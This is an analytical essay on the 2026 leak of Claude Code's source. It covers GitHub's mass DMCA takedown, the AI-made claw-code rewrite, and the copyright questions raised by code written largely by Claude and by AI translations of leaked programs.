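GitHub's takedowns affected 47,228 repositories in 2025, 51.6 percent more than in 2024, while the number of notices rose by only about a third. (Jenkins gives 47,288 repositories, apparently a slip.) August and November accounted for nearly half of the repositories. The August notice that covered 9,225 repositories would alone make up about three quarters of that month's total. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of a similar jump a year earlier, from 6,358 to 18,472 affected projects between two half-years, to a single takedown.

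The Wand-Enhancer notice of November 2026 covered 102,000 repositories, more than twice as many as all of GitHub's takedowns in 2025. Its claim that all or most of the forks infringed was much more plausible than Anthropic's, since people had forked the project to build the tool, and most forks probably contained the four files.

The Wand-Enhancer case also shows that a warning helps only those who read it in time. By November 11, the project's developer had deleted the four files from the repository and its history. When Van der Sar checked later that month, the main repository was online with about 1,100 forks, apparently made after the cleanup, but at least some older forks were still disabled. Their owners could have saved them by deleting the same files if they had read GitHub's message in time. GitHub offers a second window of about one business day, but only to users who write to say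 that they missed the first. Many people who had forked the project once to build a program had probably stopped paying attention to their copies. The developer still retired the project on November 20.

Web Sheriff, the anti-piracy firm that sent the notice for WeMod, also used it to threaten legal proceedings against everyone who helped the "pirates", naming GitHub. Van der Sar found no lawsuit in federal court, but such threats help explain why a host might still want its safe harbor after *Cox*.

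### Proposals for reform

Jenkins reports that developers suggested requiring senders to pay a refundable deposit. Presumably they would lose it if the notice was wrong, which would discourage carelessness. A flat deposit would have done little here because Anthropic sent only one notice, so the deposit would have to grow with the number of repositories. At $10 each, the deposit for the network would have been $81,000, which Anthropic could easily afford but which is unusual enough to make a lawyer ask why it was so high. Someone would also have to decide which notices were wrong, and the takedown system is fast because it doesn't require that decision.

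Jenkins also criticizes the removal of material without evidence or a court order. Requiring a court order would protect lawful forks far better than a deposit, but it would make takedowns useless against a leak. Developers were copying Claude Code every hour, so anyone interested would have had a copy before a judge issued an order a week later. Courts also could not review the volume of complaints. Copyright owners reported more than 14 million web addresses a day to Google Search in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Even a one-dollar deposit on each would tie up $14 million a day, and large companies could afford deposits more easily than an independent photographer or programmer whose work was stolen. The law also gives copyright owners fast removal in return for hosts' protection from liability, an exchange that the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for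 Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls a "grand bargain".

GitHub could fix much of the problem without a new law, because a handful of notices can cause the worst errors. Its lawyers and engineers already review complaints that a project bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted work. GitHub received 645 of these claims in 2025, and it leaves the project online if the reviewers cannot tell whether the claim is valid. When a sender asks it to disable a whole network of forks, GitHub could take down the listed repositories at once, then check a random sample of the others before disabling any of them. Some unlisted copies would stay online for a few more hours. On March 31, the 97 listed repositories would have gone offline just as fast, and the lawful forks would probably have stayed up.

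## The rewrites made within hours

Checking a sample of forks would have protected the lawful repositories, but it would not have removed claw-code, the most popular project to come out of the leak. Its maker, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin, put the leaked source on GitHub on the morning of March 31. Jin replaced it with a rewrite in another programming language hours before Anthropic's notice arrived.

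### How Jin made claw-code

Jin knew Claude Code unusually well. Ten days before the leak, the Wall Street Journal reported that Jin had used 25 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) in Claude Code the previous year. In February, Jin had flown to San Francisco for a party for the tool's first anniversary.

Jin described the rewrite in the README on the front page of Claw Code (2026). Jin woke at 4 a.m. on March 31 to a phone full of notifications about the leak. Jin's girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action over the copy on Jin's computer, so Jin ported the core features to Python and published the result before sunrise.

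The README gives no time zone for Jin's waking at 4 a.m., but only US Pacific time fits. Anthropic released version 2.1.88 at 8:21 p.m. New York time on March 30, according to CloudInsight's *Claude Code Source Leak Explained*. At 4 a.m. in Korea that version had not been released, and at 4 a.m. in New York Chaofan Shou had probably not posted about it. Jin's first surviving commits (saved changes, each with a time and a message) are also in Pacific time. Jin therefore woke at about 7 a.m. New York time.

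Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, did most of the rewriting. Jin directed it through oh-my-codex, a tool by the developer Yeachan Heo that coordinates Codex agents. In one mode, several agents reviewed the code in parallel. In another, an agent repeatedly carried out a task and checked the result before going on. Jin wrote that the whole session was run this way, from reading the original program's structure to producing Python code with tests.

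The repository did hold the leaked code at first. The earliest entry in the commit log of Claw Code (2026), from 10:17 a.m. New York time, records the removal of the "old tracked TypeScript snapshot" from the project's history. An AI agent apparently wrote the message, since it refers to what the "user" wanted. This was probably the repository heise had described as a complete snapshot for research and teaching. A catalogue of GitHub projects also lists it under two other names, *claude-code* and *clawd-code*. Jenkins quotes a later disclaimer that the repository is "now" centered on Python, which is accurate but easy to miss.

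Deleting files from a repository normally leaves the old versions readable in its history, so the agent reduced the history to a single commit. This removed the leaked files from Jin's own repository, but forks made earlier that morning still contained them.

In explaining the switch, Jin's README mentions "legal and ethical questions" and an essay, included in the repository, on whether AI rewrites that weaken open-source licenses are legitimate even if legal. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, reported a more practical aim. A programmer had written on GitHub that the rewrite was meant to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The passage doesn't name the programmer, but the description fits Jin.

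### What the first version could do

The Python version could not do what Claude Code does. The README's overview lists eight source files, compared with about 1,900 in the leak. The eight files held lists of the original program's commands and tools, and code for printing summaries of the port's progress. None of the commands in the instructions sent a request to a model or edited a file. Jin acknowledged that the port was not a complete replacement and had fewer working parts than the original.

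Natural 20 ran the headline "claude code got cloned in 2 hours", a considerable exaggeration. By then, Jin had reproduced something closer to an outline of Claude Code than a copy of it.

One of the commands compared the port with a copy of the leaked code, if the user had one stored locally, to measure how much was still missing. Jin called the project a clean-room rewrite, but that method requires that the people writing the new program have never seen the old code, and Jin's process began with reading it. This does not settle whether the port infringes Anthropic's copyright.

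The first version that worked as a coding agent was a port to Rust, a language suited to fast programs. A commit at 6:44 p.m. New York time, less than 12 hours after Jin woke up, describes the Rust tool as ready to download and run. According to another commit an hour later, the automated tests passed, but nobody had tried the tool's interactive commands in a live conversation with a model.

A later README, preserved in a fork of Claw Code, credits the Rust port to oh-my-opencode, a tool by the developer Yeongyu Kim, and says an agent called Sisyphus implemented it. The version reproduced in There's AI For That's *Claw Code* gives oh-my-codex more of the credit. Jenkins writes that xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave Jin free credits, which Jin said had "greatly helped".

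On April 5 the maintainers rewrote the README to make Rust the main version. Like Claude Code, the program was only a harness, so users still had to connect it to a model, normally by paying Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider.

### Whether the rewrite came before the takedown

The Journal reports that the programmer rewrote Claude Code after Anthropic had asked GitHub to remove the copies. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* gives the same order. Piracy Monitor's *Human error leaks underpinnings of Anthropic's Claude Code to competitors* reports instead that the programmer acted because takedowns seemed likely. The order of events can be checked against the commit times.

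| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 8:21 p.m. | Anthropic releases version 2.1.88 |
| March 31, by 4:23 a.m. | Shou posts the discovery on X |
| March 31, about 7 a.m. | Jin wakes up |
| March 31, 10:17 a.m. | Jin's repository drops the leaked code and keeps the Python port |
| March 31, 11:16 a.m. | Jin presents the project as Claw Code and announces a Rust version |
| March 31, 6:44 p.m. | The Rust tool is ready to run |
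| March 31, late in the day | GitHub receives Anthropic's notice |
| April 1, morning | The takedown of about 8,100 repositories has taken effect |

The Python version came first, probably by most of a day. The Rust tool is harder to place in the sequence because the exact hour of the notice isn't public, but the tool was certainly running before the takedown's effects became widely known on Wednesday.

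Commit times come from the programmer's own computer and can be falsified. There is little reason to suspect these, because they make Jin look slower than the README does. 10:17 a.m. in New York was shortly after sunrise in California. Schechner may have been describing the order in which the public noticed the two events, or the work on the Rust version, which continued for weeks. Piracy Monitor's account fits the commit times best, and Jin's girlfriend's fear of legal action suggests the same motive.

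The order of events also helps explain why the takedown missed claw-code. By the time GitHub received the notice, its main repository no longer contained the leaked files, and it was outside the fork network that GitHub disabled. If Anthropic had sent its notice at 9 a.m., its lawyers could probably have listed Jin's repository as a plain copy.

### What the stars and forks count

Much of the coverage measured the leak by counting stars and forks, often without naming the repository. A star is a one-click bookmark on GitHub. It shows that someone noticed a project and perhaps wanted to find it again, but users can star a program without downloading or running it.

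Claw-code's README announced 50,000 stars at 7:08 p.m. on March 31. Natural 20 reports that the repository reached 100,000 stars within 24 hours, and 136,000 stars and 102,000 forks within 48. Some early coverage gives a figure of 30,000 stars, which is consistent with the same repository earlier on March 31.

The README's claim that the project reached 50,000 stars two hours after publication is doubtful. The maintainers announced the record almost nine hours after the Python version replaced the leaked code. If the claim were true, they would have waited hours to mention a record they were plainly proud of.

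Other figures are supposedly for the leaked code. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports more than 41,500 forks, and *Inside Claude Code* more than 40,000. The news site NCT reports 84,000 stars, a figure often given alongside 82,000 forks.

None of the fork counts can belong to nirholas/claude-code, whose network had only about 8,100 repositories. Claw-code is the only project from the leak known to have reached such totals, and by Natural 20's count it passed all of them within two days. The figures are therefore most likely counts of claw-code, taken at different times on March 31 and April 1. The confusion is understandable, because the claw-code repository had held the leaked code on the morning of the rewrite. GitHub keeps a project's stars when its owner changes the contents, so stars given to the leaked code also counted toward the rewrite.

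The forks may be more informative. Popular projects usually have several times as many stars as forks, but claw-code gained three forks for every four stars in its first two days. By the end of May it had 192,918 stars and 109,979 forks, according to Gitpedia's *Claw code*. It had added about 57,000 stars since early April but only 8,000 forks, or roughly one for every seven stars. One plausible explanation is that many early visitors wanted their own copy because they expected a takedown, and later visitors saw less need for one because the repository had survived.

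The project also advertised itself as the fastest in GitHub's history to reach 50,000 stars, and later 100,000. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* and Jenkins both broadened this to "GitHub's fastest-growing repository". On GitHub's blog, Cochran (2026), *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, gives that title to OpenClaw, a separate AI agent project. Both claims could be true if claw-code reached 100,000 stars faster but OpenClaw grew faster over several months. GitHub is the better authority on which repository grew fastest overall, since it holds the data.

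### One agent to describe, another to write

At least one other group tried to keep the leaked code away from whatever wrote the new program. A reader in Slashdot's April 1 discussion described a Rust project that used two AI agents. The first read the leaked code and wrote a specification of what the program should do. The second received only the specification and wrote Rust code to match it. This was apparently a project that another reader had linked to earlier that afternoon, which was under a different account from Jin's.

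This copies the traditional clean-room method, in which one team studies a program and another builds the replacement. AI agents make it much cheaper. Without them, a company might need months and two sets of engineers, partly because a programmer who has read the original can't forget it. A new agent session starts with no memory of what another session has read.

The arrangement protects against copying only if the specification leaves out how the original works. A function-by-function description that kept the names and order would pass on much of the program's design even if the second agent never saw the code. Another reader said that in clean-room work generally, the first team should document what a program does but not how it does it.

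Slashdot readers also argued about whether the second agent might have seen the original code during training. It is unlikely to have seen version 2.1.88, which was a day old, unless Anthropic had trained a model on its own private code. But developers had posted code from an earlier version on GitHub in 2025, and a model trained on public repositories could have learned from that.

The reader's comment is weak evidence that the developers followed the procedure. Even examining the finished program would not establish whether they did, because the program does not show which files an agent opened while writing it.

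OpenCode existed before the leak, so it cannot have begun as a copy of the leaked code, although some coverage grouped it with the projects that grew out of the leak. It is an open-source coding agent, which *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) lists alongside tools such as Aider and Cline. According to CloudInsight's timeline, Anthropic sent OpenCode a legal threat on March 21, ten days before the leak. Claw-code's own history also indicates that OpenCode came first, since oh-my-opencode, the tool behind the Rust port, works by directing OpenCode agents. OpenCode's developers could still have borrowed ideas from the leak afterward, but that would not make their project a rewrite.

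### What became of claw-code

Within days, claw-code moved from Jin's account to UltraWorkers, a group that builds tools for running coding agents. According to a notice on the repository, it was temporarily locked during the transfer, and work would continue in a second repository, claw-code-parity. On April 4 the maintainers replaced a request to sponsor Jin with a mention of UltraWorkers. They later unlocked the original repository.

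The maintainers also removed some references to Anthropic's product from the README. Jin had originally described a rewrite that captured the design of "Claude Code's agent harness". In the later text this became "Claw Code's agent harness", so the README now described the project as a rewrite of itself.

Ordinary users had more basic problems. According to the commit log, some could not find the program after building it. Others installed an abandoned package with the same name, which only displayed a notice that it had been renamed. The maintainers spent much of April adding instructions for such problems.

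By June 2026 UltraWorkers had stopped recommending *Claw Code* for real work. Its README calls it "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and refers people who want a working tool to LazyCodex and Gajae-Code. AI agents maintained the repository, which had 1,680 commits. GHTrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) counted more than 193,000 stars that month and advised readers not to mistake attention for stability. About 70 percent of those stars dated from the repository's first two days.

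As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has never sent a takedown notice or filed a lawsuit against claw-code. The repository was still online on April 30, when Jenkins wrote about it, and in June. Anthropic had acted against OpenAGI in March 2025, but that complaint was simple because the program contained Anthropic's own files. Claw-code's makers say their program contains none and that independent audits have confirmed this, although Jenkins points out that this remains legally untested.

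One can only guess why Anthropic left the project alone. A complaint would have forced the company to argue that an AI translation of a program written largely by AI infringes copyright, a dilemma that heise online pointed out at the time. It would also have come just after Anthropic apologized for disabling thousands of lawful forks. By the summer, Anthropic had little to gain from a complaint, since claw-code's maintainers were telling people to use something else.

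## Whether code written mostly by Claude can be copyrighted

Anthropic's notice relied on its copyright in the leaked program. Anthropic almost certainly holds a copyright in parts of Claude Code, which is enough to act against someone who copies the whole program. But it may hold no copyright in many individual passages, because US law requires a human author and Anthropic's staff had spent months telling the public that Claude wrote nearly all of their code. Shortly after the leak, wshoffner.dev went too far in suggesting, based on these two facts, that Anthropic might not own Claude Code.

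### What Anthropic's staff said

Boris Cherny gave the most detailed figures. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on December 27, 2025, he reported landing 259 pull requests in thirty days, which added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. He said that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, had written "every single line".

A month later Cherny wrote that the share had been 100 percent for "two+ months" and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports this post alongside lower figures from an Anthropic spokesperson, who put Claude's share at 70 to 90 percent across the company and about 90 percent for Claude Code.

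Cherny repeated the claim in a talk on March 11, 2026. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), he had not written a line of code since November. Fortune (2026) reports that in June he told a conference he had not written any for about eight months, and that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code".

Cherny's 100 percent figure mostly describes his own work since about November 2025, some five months before the leak. Claude Code had been public since February 2025. His June remark was about the whole program, but he made it ten weeks after the leak, and he claimed more than the spokesperson had.

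The spokesperson's figure of 90 percent is the best one for the leaked code, because it describes Claude Code as a whole and is only two months older than the leak. If it refers to lines in the program, humans had written about 51,000 of the 512,000 leaked lines. The human share could be larger if the figure refers only to recent changes, because humans may have written more of the older code.

Anthropic changes Claude Code so quickly that old code may not last long. Cherny removed 38,000 lines in one month, equal to 7 percent of the leaked program, although Claude may have written some of them only days earlier. Anyone who kept a copy of the version leaked in 2025 could roughly check how much old code survived by looking for matching passages in version 2.1.88.

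Nolan writes that Claude Code is written "by" Claude Code, whereas Jenkins quotes a version that says "with" Claude Code. The difference matters legally because programmers also write with text editors, and nobody doubts that the programmer is the author. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something in between when he said that some of the company's engineers let the model write the code and concentrate on editing it.

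Anthropic sells Claude, so its staff had a commercial reason to emphasize how much of the code Claude wrote, but in court the company would want to minimize it. The record of changes in its private repository would be better evidence than statements made for either purpose.

### What *Thaler* left open

The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by an AI system called the "Creativity Machine". The computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who built the system, applied for copyright and listed the machine as the author, but the Copyright Office refused. On March 18, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously upheld the refusal (Bomboy, 2025, *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*). The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026, four weeks before the leak.

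Thaler's case was unusually easy to decide because he conceded that no human had contributed anything creative (AI Law Wiki, *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026*, 2026). He later argued that he was the author because he had given the AI its instructions. Ball's *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (2026) explains that both courts rejected this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office first.

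To claim copyright in code written mostly by Claude, Anthropic would need to argue that the engineers who directed Claude count as authors. *Thaler* means that Claude cannot be an author, but it doesn't decide whether an engineer who directs Claude is one. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case is not a ruling on the merits, and the appeals court's decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, where Anthropic is based and would probably sue. Mayer Brown (2026) found in March 2026 that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office had said clearly how much human contribution is enough.

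People who claim authorship of AI output often rely on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. A printing company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a camera, not a person, had made the picture. The Court disagreed. Sarony had arranged the scene, and the Court called the photograph "the product of plaintiff's intellectual invention", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

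Like Sarony, an engineer directing Claude decides what the result should be. But Sarony could see the composition before taking the picture, while an engineer who asks for a new feature usually doesn't know how the code will look until Claude has written it. The comparison is stronger if the engineer specifies the structure in advance or has Claude revise the code until it has the intended form.

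### The Copyright Office's test and the *Allen* case

The Copyright Office set out its own test in Part 2 of its report on AI, published in January 2025. According to Jenkins's summary, the Office refuses protection where the AI system, rather than the person, determines "the traditional elements of authorship". In a program, these would include the choice and order of statements, the names, and the division into functions, where the program's purpose leaves a choice. An engineer who requests a feature and accepts Claude's first answer has decided what the program does, but hardly any of these elements.

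The Office's earlier decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, shows how it separates the parts of a mixed work. Kashtanova made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The Office first registered the book, then reconsidered, according to a Verge report reproduced by TechYes. It kept protection for her text and her selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but canceled it for the pictures.

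A person's arrangement of material can qualify for copyright even when AI generated all of the material. The Copyright Office at first rejected *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image composed entirely of AI-generated pieces. It registered the image after the applicant showed control over where each piece was placed, according to a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*.

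*Allen v. Perlmutter* may be the first case in which a court decides whether prompts alone can make someone an author. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* by entering prompts and revisions into Midjourney at least 624 times and then editing the image (Reed Smith, 2025). The picture won a state art competition, but the Copyright Office refused to register it.

Allen sued in Colorado, and in August 2025 he asked the court to overturn the refusal without a trial. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he stresses that nobody accuses him of copying and that a prizewinning picture can hardly be "garden variety". These points show that the picture is original, but not that Allen rather than Midjourney determined how it looks.

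In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed on January 16, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office asked the court to uphold the refusal. The Office's position is that no number of prompts makes the user the author, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. It says Allen could have registered his own edits if he had disclaimed the parts Midjourney made.

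*Allen v. Perlmutter* was still pending on May 28, 2026, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* The Artificial Inventor Project's list of filings in the case showed no ruling at the end of August.

A victory for Allen would help Anthropic only somewhat. His prompts described how a picture should look, which copyright covers, while engineers' prompts often describe what a program should do, which copyright doesn't cover. A court could hold that 624 prompts about appearance made Allen an author and still hold that a prompt like "make this command retry when the network fails" doesn't make an engineer one. If Allen loses, Anthropic could still rely on its engineers' edits, which the Copyright Office accepts in principle as a basis for copyright.

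### What Anthropic could still claim

Anthropic's best reply is that it doesn't need a copyright in every line. Its engineers wrote some of the code by hand, particularly in the early versions, and edited some of what Claude produced. They also decided how to divide the program into files and what to put in each, except where they left this to Claude. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) otherwise stresses the weakness of Anthropic's position, but considers it clear that people made creative choices about the program's architecture. The system prompts may also help because they are English prose, which leaves the writer far more freedom than code does, though Anthropic would have to show that people wrote them.

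Suppose a 400-line file checks whether the model may delete something on the user's computer, and Anthropic's records show who wrote each part.

| Part of the file | How it came about | What copyright probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–80 | An engineer wrote them by hand in 2025 | The engineer's wording, where the task left a choice |
| Lines 81–320 | Claude wrote them after a two-sentence request, and the engineer accepted them unchanged | Nothing, under the Copyright Office's test |
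| Lines 321–400 | Claude wrote a draft, and the engineer reorganized it and rewrote half | The engineer's changes |
| The file as a whole | The engineer chose which checks to include and how to group them | The selection and arrangement, if they are creative |

Someone who uploads the whole file copies the handwritten lines, the engineer's changes and the arrangement. Anthropic could object to that even though Claude wrote most of the file. But someone who copies only lines 81 to 320, which make up 60 percent of the file, probably copies nothing that Anthropic owns. If the engineer had spent an afternoon telling Claude how to structure those lines, whether Anthropic owns them might depend on *Allen*.

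The people who posted the repositories that Anthropic listed in its notice had copied the whole program, including whatever humans had written, so doubts about whether Claude's share can be copyrighted are a poor defense for them. Those doubts matter much more for someone who borrows a few functions. They also matter for claw-code, since a rewrite infringes only if it copies expression that Anthropic owns.

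Some lawyers are more pessimistic. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) advises companies that copyright doesn't protect source code that was "largely 'vibe coded'" or created by an AI agent. That warning is reasonable for passages like lines 81 to 320, but no court has held that the human-written parts of a program lose protection because AI wrote most of the program.

Copyright also shouldn't depend on whether code was "vibe coded." Michels and colleagues use the term for programmers who run AI-written code without reading it, and exclude those who review, test and understand it. But a programmer who reads and approves 240 lines hasn't written any of them. Cherny's figures are awkward for Anthropic. At 22 pull requests a day, he would have had less than half an hour for each in a ten-hour day, and he says he changed nothing by hand. He may have given Claude detailed instructions,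 but whether that would make him the author is the question in *Allen*.

### Why Anthropic could send a notice without proving authorship

Anthropic didn't have to answer any of these questions on March 31. The sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to show who wrote the work or that it is registered, and GitHub doesn't ask whether the author was human.

Unlike sending a takedown notice, suing over a work that originates in the United States normally requires the owner to register the copyright first. The application must disclose AI-generated material and limit the claim to what humans contributed. Anthropic would therefore have to tell the Copyright Office that Claude wrote much of Claude Code, and could lose the registration if it knowingly left this out. If the Office refused the application, Anthropic could still sue, but a judge would have to consider whether the refusal was right.

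It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has registered the code, according to The Innovation Attorney. The registration date affects how much money Anthropic could recover. An owner who registers within three months of first publication can claim legal costs and statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of loss. If the leak was the first publication of the readable code, that period ended on June 30, 2026. An owner who registers later can generally recover only its actual losses and the copier's profits for copying that began before registration. Losses would be hard to prove, since many people running a copy would still be paying Anthropic for access to Claude.

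A user whose copy was taken down could have filed a counter notice stating that Anthropic had no copyright in the code. Anthropic would then have had to sue or let GitHub restore the copy. But the user would have risked a lawsuit over a wholesale copy, the kind of copying Anthropic is best placed to stop.

Anthropic has little reason to start such a case itself. Ball suggests that the leaked code could set the precedent on AI authorship, but doubts that the company will want to pursue it. A lawsuit seems even less likely since October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer shares to the public. Investors and competitors would learn from a defeat which parts of Claude Code anyone may copy, while a victory would add little against the plain copies that GitHub already removes on request.

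## Whether a rewritten version infringes

Suppose people wrote enough of the leaked code for Anthropic to own a copyright in it. Anthropic could then have lawfully sent GitHub a notice against claw-code, the AI-made rewrite that its takedown did not cover, as long as it honestly believed that claw-code infringed. It is harder to say whether claw-code actually infringes, and no court has ruled on that. A program does not infringe just by doing the same job as another, but it can infringe if it closely follows the other's code, even in a different programming language.

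### Function, expression and translation

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. So anyone may write a program that, like Claude Code, reads files, asks for permission, runs commands and sends the results to a model. Anthropic would need a patent to stop competitors from using a method, and it could get one only if the method were new and not obvious.

A copyright owner controls derivative works, such as translations, as well as the exact text. A French translation of an English novel shares almost no wording with the original, but the translator still needs permission. Freire (2026) writes in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that translating software into another programming language may likewise create a derivative work if the translation carries over protected expression. The translator's own additions don't change that.

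A program may infringe another's copyright even if it is written in a different language. Nintendo's game console accepted only cartridges containing a program called 10NES, and Atari wrote a program called Rabbit that also unlocked the console. Rabbit ran on a different chip and was in a different language, so its individual instructions differed from Nintendo's. The appeals court still found that Nintendo would probably prove infringement, in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992). Rabbit had two features that a programmer starting from scratch would have had no reason to include. It shut down when it received a wrong message, as 10NES did, although this did nothing to unlock the console, and it had equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from 10NES in 1987.

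Courts protect some of a program's structure as well as its text, because otherwise a plagiarist "would escape by immaterial variations", as a judge put it in 1930. Some commentary on the leak overlooks this and goes too far. According to wshoffner.dev, Anthropic "can't touch" the rewrites because they are new code in a new language, and copyright never covers a program's architecture. Ball writes that copyright stops applying once somebody changes the order of operations.

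### The *Altai* test on a small function

The best-known method for separating a program's expression from its function comes from the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1992), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. The court in Atari's case drew on it while applying the law of the Ninth Circuit, which would also govern a lawsuit by Anthropic in California. The test has three steps:

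1. **Abstraction:** The court divides the original program into levels, from the lines of code up to the program's overall purpose.
2. **Filtration:** At each level, the court removes what copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison:** The court checks whether the second program copies any of what remains, and how important the copied part is to the original.

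Suppose a coding agent contains this invented TypeScript function, which decides whether to ask the user before running a command:

```typescript
function needsApproval(command: string): boolean {
  let worry = 0;
  if (command.includes("rm ")) worry += 3;
  if (command.includes("sudo ")) worry += 3;
  if (command.includes("format a:")) worry += 1;
  return worry >= 3;
}
```

The command `rm` deletes files, and `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. Each adds three points, and the function prompts the user if the total is at least three. The last check, for a command that erases floppy disks, adds only one point, so it can never change the result.

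One developer gives this code to an AI agent and asks for the same thing in Python:

```python
def needs_approval(command):
    worry = 0
    if "rm " in command: worry += 3
    if "sudo " in command: worry += 3
    if "format a:" in command: worry += 1
    return worry >= 3
```

Another developer gives an agent only a description: "Ask the user before running a command that deletes files or uses administrator rights." The agent writes:

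```python
RISKY = {"rm", "sudo"}

def ask_first(command):
    return any(word in RISKY for word in command.split())
```

The test treats the two Python versions very differently.

| Element of the original | Does copyright protect it? | Line-by-line version | Version from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before risky commands | No, this is an idea | Same | Same |
| Looking for `rm` and `sudo` | No, the operating system determines these names | Same | Same |
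| Adding up points | Probably not, this is a method | Same | Absent |
| The name `worry`, the number of points and the order of the checks | Possibly, because the programmer had other choices | Same | Absent |
| The useless floppy-disk check | Possibly, because nothing required it | Same | Absent |

The line-by-line version also repeats a mistake in the original. Both search for "rm" followed by a space anywhere in the command, so they require approval for the harmless `echo farm animals`. Courts regard shared errors as some of the best evidence of copying. The version written from the description compares whole words, so it doesn't have this problem.

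A court would be unlikely to find infringement over a function this short, because it leaves the programmer few choices. But the leaked program had 512,000 lines, and a translation that kept the programmers' choices throughout would copy a lot of expression.

In *Altai*, very little survived the filtration step. Altai's scheduling software used a component called OSCAR to run on different operating systems. A programmer named Claude Arney had copied about 30 percent of OSCAR version 3.4 from ADAPTER, a program owned by Arney's former employer, Computer Associates, and the trial court awarded the employer $364,444. Altai then had other programmers rewrite OSCAR as version 3.5. Judge Walker's 1992 opinion for the appeals court found no infringement in the new version at any level. Its code no longer resembled ADAPTER's. The programs still passed some of the same information between their parts,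 but most of these similarities were functional or in the public domain, and the rest were too minor to matter. The operating systems dictated which services both programs requested, and the overall organization was too simple and obvious to count.

### Applying the test to claw-code

The test could give different results for claw-code's two versions. The first, in Python, contained mainly lists of Claude Code's commands and tools. Individual names are too short for copyright, so Anthropic could claim at most the selection and arrangement of the lists. This version's eight files were too few to hold a translation of Claude Code's 1,900, although Freire writes that the developer translated "the entire codebase". A full translation would be much more likely to infringe.

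The Rust version is a working coding agent, so it could contain far more copied material. Freire thinks Anthropic could argue that a rewrite infringes if it has the same architecture and structure, though a takedown notice on that basis would be more legally complicated than one against a plain copy. Anthropic would have to identify particular choices that nothing required, like the floppy-disk check. Claw-code's command for comparing the port with the leaked files would help Anthropic show that the port's makers worked from the original, but a port can match a list of functions without copying the code behind them.

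Sigrid Jin, who made claw-code, may have infringed before finishing the rewrite. Judge Reinhardt's 1992 opinion in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.* held that copies made along the way can infringe even if the final product does not. Jin had published the leaked code for a few hours and had given it to OpenAI's Codex to work from. But a takedown notice only gets a host to remove material that is still there, and Jin had deleted the leaked files from the repository before Anthropic complained, so Anthropic would have to sue Jin over the earlier copies.

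### Why claw-code was not a clean-room rewrite

The clean-room method separates the team that studies a program from a second team that writes the new one from a specification. *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) traces the method to 1984, when Phoenix Technologies used it to reproduce the startup software of IBM's personal computer.

Altai did something similar. It locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER and kept Arney out of the project. Eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version of OSCAR then spent about six months rewriting it from a description of the operating system services it needed.

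The method is useful because owners usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two programs are substantially similar. If the second team never had access, any similarity must come from chance or from the demands of the task. A developer who has read the original can't offer this explanation, and may repeat its choices from memory without noticing. An AI agent with access to the original files can repeat those choices without relying on memory.

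Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but Codex wrote it using the leaked code as input. Gregg and Koustenis therefore think it doesn't matter whether Jin personally read every line.

This doesn't mean that claw-code infringes. In *Altai*, the courts assumed for the sake of argument that the eight programmers had access to ADAPTER, but still found the new version lawful because it was not substantially similar. The law therefore doesn't require the clean-room method, which is a way to prove that a program is independent.

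Developers had argued about this question a few weeks before the leak, after the maintainer of chardet, an open-source Python library, rewrote it with AI and released it under a more permissive license. A critic quoted by Willison objected that the people behind the rewrite had "ample exposure" to the old code. The maintainer, who had worked on the library for over a decade, admitted that there had been no strict separation between people who knew the old code and those writing the new version, but he called such separation "a means to an end, not the end itself".

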